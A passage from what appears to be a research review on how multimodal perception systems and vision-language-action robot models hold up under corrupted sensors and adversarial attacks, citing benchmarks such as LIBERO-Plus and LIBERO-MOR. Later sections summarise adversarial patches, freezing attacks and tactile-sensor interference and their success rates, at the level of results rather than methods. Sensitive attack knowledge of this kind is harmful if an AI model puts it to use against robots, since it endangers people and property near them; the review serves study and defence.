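| Change | Fall in RADIANT's mAP (%) | Fall in CRN's mAP (%) | Rise in Cam&mmWave's average error (%) |
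|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: Gaussian blur | 25 | 25 | 417 |
| Camera: vertical motion blur | 25 | 25 | 412 |
| Camera: distorting lens | 26 | 23 | 280 |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Radar: 50% more points, all false | 2 | 7 | 2 |

Vertical motion blur reduced RADIANT's mAP from 0.363 to 0.272 and CRN's from 0.473 to 0.354. The strongest radar distance errors reduced RADIANT's mAP from 0.380 to 0.365 and CRN's from 0.575 to 0.530. The table gives percentages because the starting scores differ between the camera and radar tests.

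Zhou and colleagues call all of these changes attacks, and an attacker could cause some of them, for instance by using sound to shake a camera's stabiliser. But nobody computed them to fool a particular network, so their effects are closer to those of common corruptions. An optimised perturbation might do more damage with a much smaller change. The table also can't show that cameras are inherently the weaker sensor, because there is no common scale for comparing the strength of the camera and radar changes.

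The damage to the camera side may also be greater than it looks. The team altered only images from the front camera, and nuScenes cars carry six. At the strongest settings, most of the eight camera changes left RADIANT with a score of about 0.27 and CRN with about 0.35, probably because the front view had become almost useless and the remaining score came from the other cameras.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how these systems use radar. The camera supplies most of the information, and the systems discard or give little weight to radar points that don't fit what the camera network has found. This filtering limits the harm from false radar points, but it also means that correct ones can do little to recover a detection when the camera fails. The team concludes that fusion doesn't by itself guarantee robustness.

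### Why the results differ

The 2020 and 2021 studies seem to disagree partly because the researchers tested different things. Wang and colleagues tested whether fusion was more robust than a single sensor at the same attack budget, and it usually was. Park and colleagues tested whether an image attack could defeat a fusion network at all, without setting a budget or comparing the network with a camera-only one. A fusion network can be harder to fool than a single-sensor network and still fail nearly every time against a determined attacker.

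The detector's design also affects how easily it is fooled. Park and colleagues suggest that earlier work reached a different conclusion because it joined existing networks rather than using one designed for fusion. Wang and colleagues' own tests of AVOD partly support this, since they found AVOD very vulnerable through both sensors, and more so through the lidar. They suggest that AVOD's overhead map preserves each small shift of a lidar point, while the depth images in their own networks partly smooth them out.

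The camera-radar study shows whether badly damaging the camera data or the radar data harms the performance of particular systems more. It has no camera-only baseline, so it can't show whether adding radar made those systems more robust.

### Sound and touch

There is much less evidence outside driving. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021) tested networks that recognise events from pictures and sound, with attacks on one input or both. Combining pictures and sound did not always make the networks more robust, and could make them less accurate when an input was unreliable. The suggested reason is that the networks learn to make full use of both inputs, whereas people can recognise many events by sight or sound alone.

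Touch has hardly been tested as a check on vision. A robot hand that can feel an object might detect that a picture of it is misleading, but the recent studies have tested whether an attacker can falsify the touch signal. In *Phantom Force*, Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) used electromagnetic interference on fingertip sensors that measure force magnetically. They increased the apparent force more than ninefold and turned its apparent direction by 65 degrees. A robot that relied on such a signal might drop or crush what it was holding.

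*GhostTac* (2026) also manipulates touch sensors without contact, and targets the feedback a robot hand uses to adjust its grip and identify materials. *PhantomTac* (2026) uses small magnetic tags that an attacker can leave in place. These studies show that touch is not necessarily a reliable check on vision, but they don't measure whether a robot with both senses is harder to fool than one with vision alone.

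### People's senses can mislead one another

Human perception also combines the senses, and conflicting signals can mislead it. In 1976 Harry McGurk and John MacDonald played the sound "ba" over a film of a face saying "ga". Most adults heard "da". They heard "ba" correctly with their eyes closed, so adding sight caused the error. Later studies found that some people are far more susceptible to this illusion than others.

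Other illusions involve more than one sense. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet's moving mouth. A single flash accompanied by two quick beeps can look like two flashes. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and a participant's hidden hand at the same time, and many people begin to feel the touch on the rubber hand.

These errors come from a way of combining the senses that usually works well. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of an object they could both see and feel. People's answers were close to a weighted average in which the more precise sense counts for more:

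estimate = (v/σ_v² + t/σ_t²) / (1/σ_v² + 1/σ_t²),

where v and t are the heights according to vision and touch, and σ_v and σ_t measure how much each varies. Suppose a block looks 55 millimetres high, with σ_v = 1, and feels 50 millimetres high, with σ_t = 2. The combined estimate is 54. If the view becomes blurred and σ_v rises to 4, the estimate moves to 51, closer to touch. Zhou and colleagues propose a similar kind of reweighting for cameras and radar.

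Reweighting protects against a noisy sense, but not against one that is clear and wrong. The film in the McGurk experiment is sharp, just as a network can be very confident about an attacked image. The illusions don't show that people are as easy to fool as machines, because they use large, obvious signals and nobody searches for the smallest conflict that would deceive a particular person. There is therefore no human figure to compare with the success rates of attacks on fusion networks.

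## Are robots trained to act less sensitive to changed images?

Learning to act has not made robots reliably less sensitive to changed images. In simulated tests, moving the camera or blurring its images can stop a robot from completing tasks it normally completes over 90% of the time. But most of these robots learned by copying recorded demonstrations, so their failures don't show what a robot could learn by exploring. The few studies comparing the two kinds of training suggest that exploring helps robots recover from disturbed movements more than it helps them handle changed images.

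### From pictures to movements

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produces movement commands for a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern VLA models share. A visual encoder, usually trained beforehand on captioned web pictures, turns each camera picture into lists of numbers. A large language model combines these with the instruction and, in many systems, with readings of the robot's joint positions. An action decoder turns the result into a command, which for a single arm typically has seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper.

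Most VLA models learn by imitation, also called behaviour cloning. People steer a robot through a task while a computer records the pictures and commands, and training then minimises

L = −E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) ].

Here aₜ is the demonstrator's command at step t, o≤ₜ is everything the sensors have recorded so far, l is the instruction, and π is the probability the model gives to that command. The loss is low when the model predicts what the demonstrator did. It doesn't depend on whether the robot would complete the task if it acted on those predictions.

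A robot works in a closed loop, where each movement changes the next picture, so it has a chance to correct mistakes. If one bad picture sends the hand a centimetre to the left of a cup, the next picture shows the gap. But if someone has knocked the camera sideways, every picture puts the cup in the wrong place and the robot repeats the error.

Mistakes can also compound. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of going off course at each of 200 steps. It spends an average of 0.2 steps off course if it always recovers by the next step, but about 19 if it never recovers. Doubling the task's length doubles the first average and nearly quadruples the second. Imitation makes recovery difficult because skilled demonstrators seldom go off course, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

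To test recovery, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint of a simulated arm for a number of steps, then released it and let the model continue with a working arm. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot finished the task.

### Moved cameras and ignored instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied seven kinds of perturbation to LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the ten models tested. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, is the average fall in success rate across all ten.

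| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | π0 | RIPT-VLA | Average fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 97.5 | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 58.3 | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 36.7 | 60 |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 | 40 |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 87.9 | 30 |
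| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 80.1 | 25 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 90.4 | 23 |

The paper's headline result, a fall in success rate from 95% to below 30% under modest changes of camera viewpoint or starting pose, describes the weaker models. Six of the ten models fell below 30% when the camera moved, while the other four still succeeded 58% to 66% of the time. Three fell below 30% when the starting pose changed.

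A camera on the robot's wrist made OpenVLA-OFT much less sensitive to movement of the camera that watches from outside, partly because the test left the wrist view unchanged. Models can often succeed with the wrist view alone. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models succeeded between 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero.

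The models seem to have memorised where things usually are. Several performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target was in a new place. The instruction also mattered less than one would expect. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one, and its performance fell substantially only on long, multi-stage tasks. When the instruction changed from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, the robot still tended to reach for the soup.

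Newer models do better. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites published averages on LIBERO-Plus of 85.7% for π0.5, the successor to π0, and 83.9% for VLANeXt. VLANeXt's designers chose its features partly by their scores on this benchmark, so its result may overstate how well it would handle other changes. Camera movement remains difficult. In Higham and colleagues' own tests with a moved camera, π0.5 succeeded 84.1% of the time on the easiest group of tasks but only 49.2% on the long ones.

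### Blur, blocked views and false body readings

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 perturbations, each at three strengths. Ten of the perturbations affect vision and three affect proprioception, the robot's sense of its own position. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three strengths.

| Model | No change | Vision changed | Body sensing changed | All 22 changes |
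|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 56.2 | 64.7 | 62.7 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 59.5 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.1 | 53.5 | 57.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 51.2 | 39.8 | 49.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 47.6 | 41.7 | 48.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 31.2 | 44.0 | 39.7 |

π0.5 held up best overall and on body sensing, while TBD-VLA held up best on vision. The next table shows how three of the models responded as the changes became stronger (success in percent at the mild, medium and strong settings).

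| Change | π0.5 | TBD-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 65.0, 34.5, 0.5 | 65.5, 66.5, 64.5 | 56.0, 26.5, 2.0 |
| 10%, 20% or 40% of the picture covered | 62.0, 45.0, 21.5 | 52.0, 42.0, 19.0 | 41.5, 17.5, 7.5 |
| Errors in the sensed position of the hand | 68.5, 48.0, 31.0 | 65.0, 39.5, 32.5 | 52.0, 24.0, 11.5 |
| Body readings missing 10%, 50% or 100% of the time | 69.5, 72.5, 70.5 | 68.0, 39.5, 0.5 | 61.0, 33.5, 6.5 |

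Covering part of the image hurt performance most across the seven models, followed by errors in the sensed hand position. The best model overall failed almost completely under strong motion blur, which barely affected TBD-VLA. π0.5 did not get any worse as its body readings disappeared, so it apparently relies on vision for these tasks, whereas TBD-VLA depends on the readings.

The drops from the unchanged condition probably overstate the effect of the perturbations. Even the faintest changes lowered π0.5's success rate by more than 20 points, with light JPEG compression reducing it from 97.0% to 74.5%. Adding one irrelevant object to the table reduced it to 75.5%, but adding five reduced it only to 93.0%, a difference too large to be chance. Something other than the perturbations may therefore have lowered success in the altered runs. Comparisons between perturbation strengths are safer,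 and the drop under blur is far too large for this problem to explain.

LIBERO-MOR also complicates the finding that OpenVLA-OFT ignores instructions. Adding a single distracting clause to an otherwise unchanged instruction reduced the model's success rate from 92.5% to 0.5%. The two benchmarks may have used differently trained versions of the model. Both results could also hold for the same model, since text in an unfamiliar format can disrupt a network that makes little use of the text's meaning.

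### The same success, different movements

A success rate does not distinguish clumsy runs from smooth ones, so Higham and colleagues looked only at successful runs and measured how long they took, how far the gripper opened and closed in total, and the motion's jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). When the camera was moved, π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded almost equally often on one group of tasks but moved very differently.

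| Moved camera, compared with normal view | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Average jerk of the hand | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

In one successful π0.5 run, the robot dropped a bowl, which might have broken on a real table, and picked it up again. Closed-loop control let the robot correct its mistake, which suggests that some models keep their success rates up partly by recovering from errors that the changed view causes.

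Across all models and conditions, success tended to fall more when these movements changed more (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.56). Success rates therefore provide some information about behaviour, but judged by them alone, π0.5 and VLANeXt would rank as equally robust here.

### Attacks on robots

Attacks designed to fool a particular model do more damage than the changes described so far, none of which was aimed at a specific model. However, most of the attacks tested on robots are visible.

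*VLA-RISK* tests whether misleading words can divert a model. Its 296 scenarios and 3,784 runs cover tabletop tasks, choosing a painting from a description, and driving. The visual tests add false labels to the scene, such as "bottle" on a cup or "red light" over a green signal. The other tests leave the images unchanged and give an impossible instruction, such as pouring a bottle upward. All three models did worse in every category. The benchmark's main figure, an attack success rate of 64%, comes from the impossible instructions, so it isn't evidence about changed images.

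Adversarial patches resemble the attacks on image classifiers more closely. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of them, and later patches have been very effective in simulation. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch computed on one model reduced another's average success rate from 98.25% to 5.75%. In the paper's "physical setting", the success rate with the patch was 40.25%.

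The effect carries over to real robots. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports 50 trials of each of two tasks, with and without an adversarial patch. With the patch, success fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. These trials didn't test a harmless patch, which matters because any unfamiliar object in view might cause some failures. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) made that comparison in simulation, where its measure of attack success was 23.5% with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary patch and 100% with the adversarial one. If ordinary patches have a similar effect on real robots, they account for only a small part of the 60- and 50-point falls.

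The same work includes a demonstration on a real arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. When the experimenters brought the printed patch into view, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they brought it back. The closed loop let the arm recover, but only after the patch was gone. Jo and colleagues' robots often couldn't recover even after the false signal had gone, perhaps because the locked joint had left them in positions unlike any in the training demonstrations.

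An attack can also stop a robot from moving. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes adversarial images that make a model stop acting and ignore further instructions, with an average success rate of 76.2% across three models. A robot that doesn't move gets nearly the same picture at the next step, so the closed loop gives it little new information that might correct the error.

The wrist camera, which helped against ordinary changes, can be a weak point under attack. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested an adversarial object that only some of a robot's cameras could see. The object lowered success by 16.2% to 21.3% when only the wrist cameras could see it, and by 11.8% to 14.9% when only the overhead camera could. Defences are at an early stage. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) report a defence that reduces the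 harm from their own patches. Defences for image classifiers have often failed against attacks adapted to them, which is a reason to see how this one holds up against such attacks before relying on it.

### Perception or control?

A robot can fail a task without misperceiving anything. Jo and colleagues increased the friction in one joint of a simulated arm to 150 times its normal value and left the cameras untouched. Averaged over the arm's seven joints, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.6% to 61.4%, though the tasks were still physically possible. The model's commands no longer produced the movements they had produced in training. Changing a robot's starting pose, one of the two most damaging changes in LIBERO-Plus, may cause failures for a similar reason.

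Benchmarks differ on whether changed images or disturbed movement commands harm performance more. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested 17 perturbations and found models most fragile when their movement commands were disturbed. Chen and colleagues found that changed vision did more harm, with models keeping 55% of their normal success, compared with 61% under disturbed commands. As in the camera and radar tests, each ranking depends on how strong the designers made each kind of change.

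LIBERO-MOR has no human baseline, and Higham and colleagues compare models only with one another, so these benchmarks show that robots are fragile but don't measure how far they fall short of people. A person could steer the same robot using the same blurred or shifted pictures, much as people already steer robots to record demonstrations. The results would help to separate errors of perception from errors of control.

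### Imitation and exploration

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and receives a reward when it makes progress or succeeds. Unlike a robot that only imitates, it experiences the results of its own mistakes and can learn to correct them. If interaction teaches robust perception, robots trained this way should be less sensitive to changed images than robots trained only to imitate.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, made the most direct comparison. They trained OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model, on a simulated pick-and-place task, either by imitation or by trial and error after a short warm-up on 140 demonstrations. Training included 16 tables, 16 objects and varied starting positions. They then tested three kinds of unfamiliar condition:

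- **Execution:** new positions for the robot and the objects, including objects that moved during the task. Trial and error gave a substantial advantage.
- **Meaning:** new objects, containers and wordings. The advantage was moderate.
- **Vision:** new tables, textures laid over the picture, and image noise. The two kinds of training did about equally well.

Other results fit this pattern. RIPT-VLA was trained further with reinforcement learning, yet its LIBERO-Plus scores are within three points of OpenVLA-OFT's for every kind of change. *VLA-RFT* (2025) reports that practice in a learned simulator improved a model's robustness by more than six points in the best cases, but its tests moved the objects, the goal or the robot and did not alter the images. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested rotated images combined with noisy movements and found that rewarding success alone was not enough.

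Training with touch may be more useful. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes robots that had touch information during training but used only vision afterwards. On a real robot with the camera's brightness halved, this method succeeded 66.25% of the time, compared with 46.25% for a rival method that predicts touch signals before acting. It also beat a vision-only method on all four tasks. Moving the cameras in simulation still reduced success for every method. The experiment supports only the claim that training with touch can make a vision-only robot less sensitive to dim images.

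These comparisons are a weak test of whether interaction can teach robust perception, because the interaction came late in training. A VLA model's visual encoder has usually already learned from web pictures, and Li and colleagues note that robot training typically leaves it frozen or changes it only slightly. Liu and colleagues also used a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network fixed. Exploration could then improve how the robot responds to what the encoder detects, but could do little to change what the encoder detects. The reward matters too, because these robots were rewarded for moving the object, while REIN-EAD, the moving-camera system that resisted patches in simulation, was rewarded for recognising it. None of these studies tested a robot whose vision had developed through exploration from the start.
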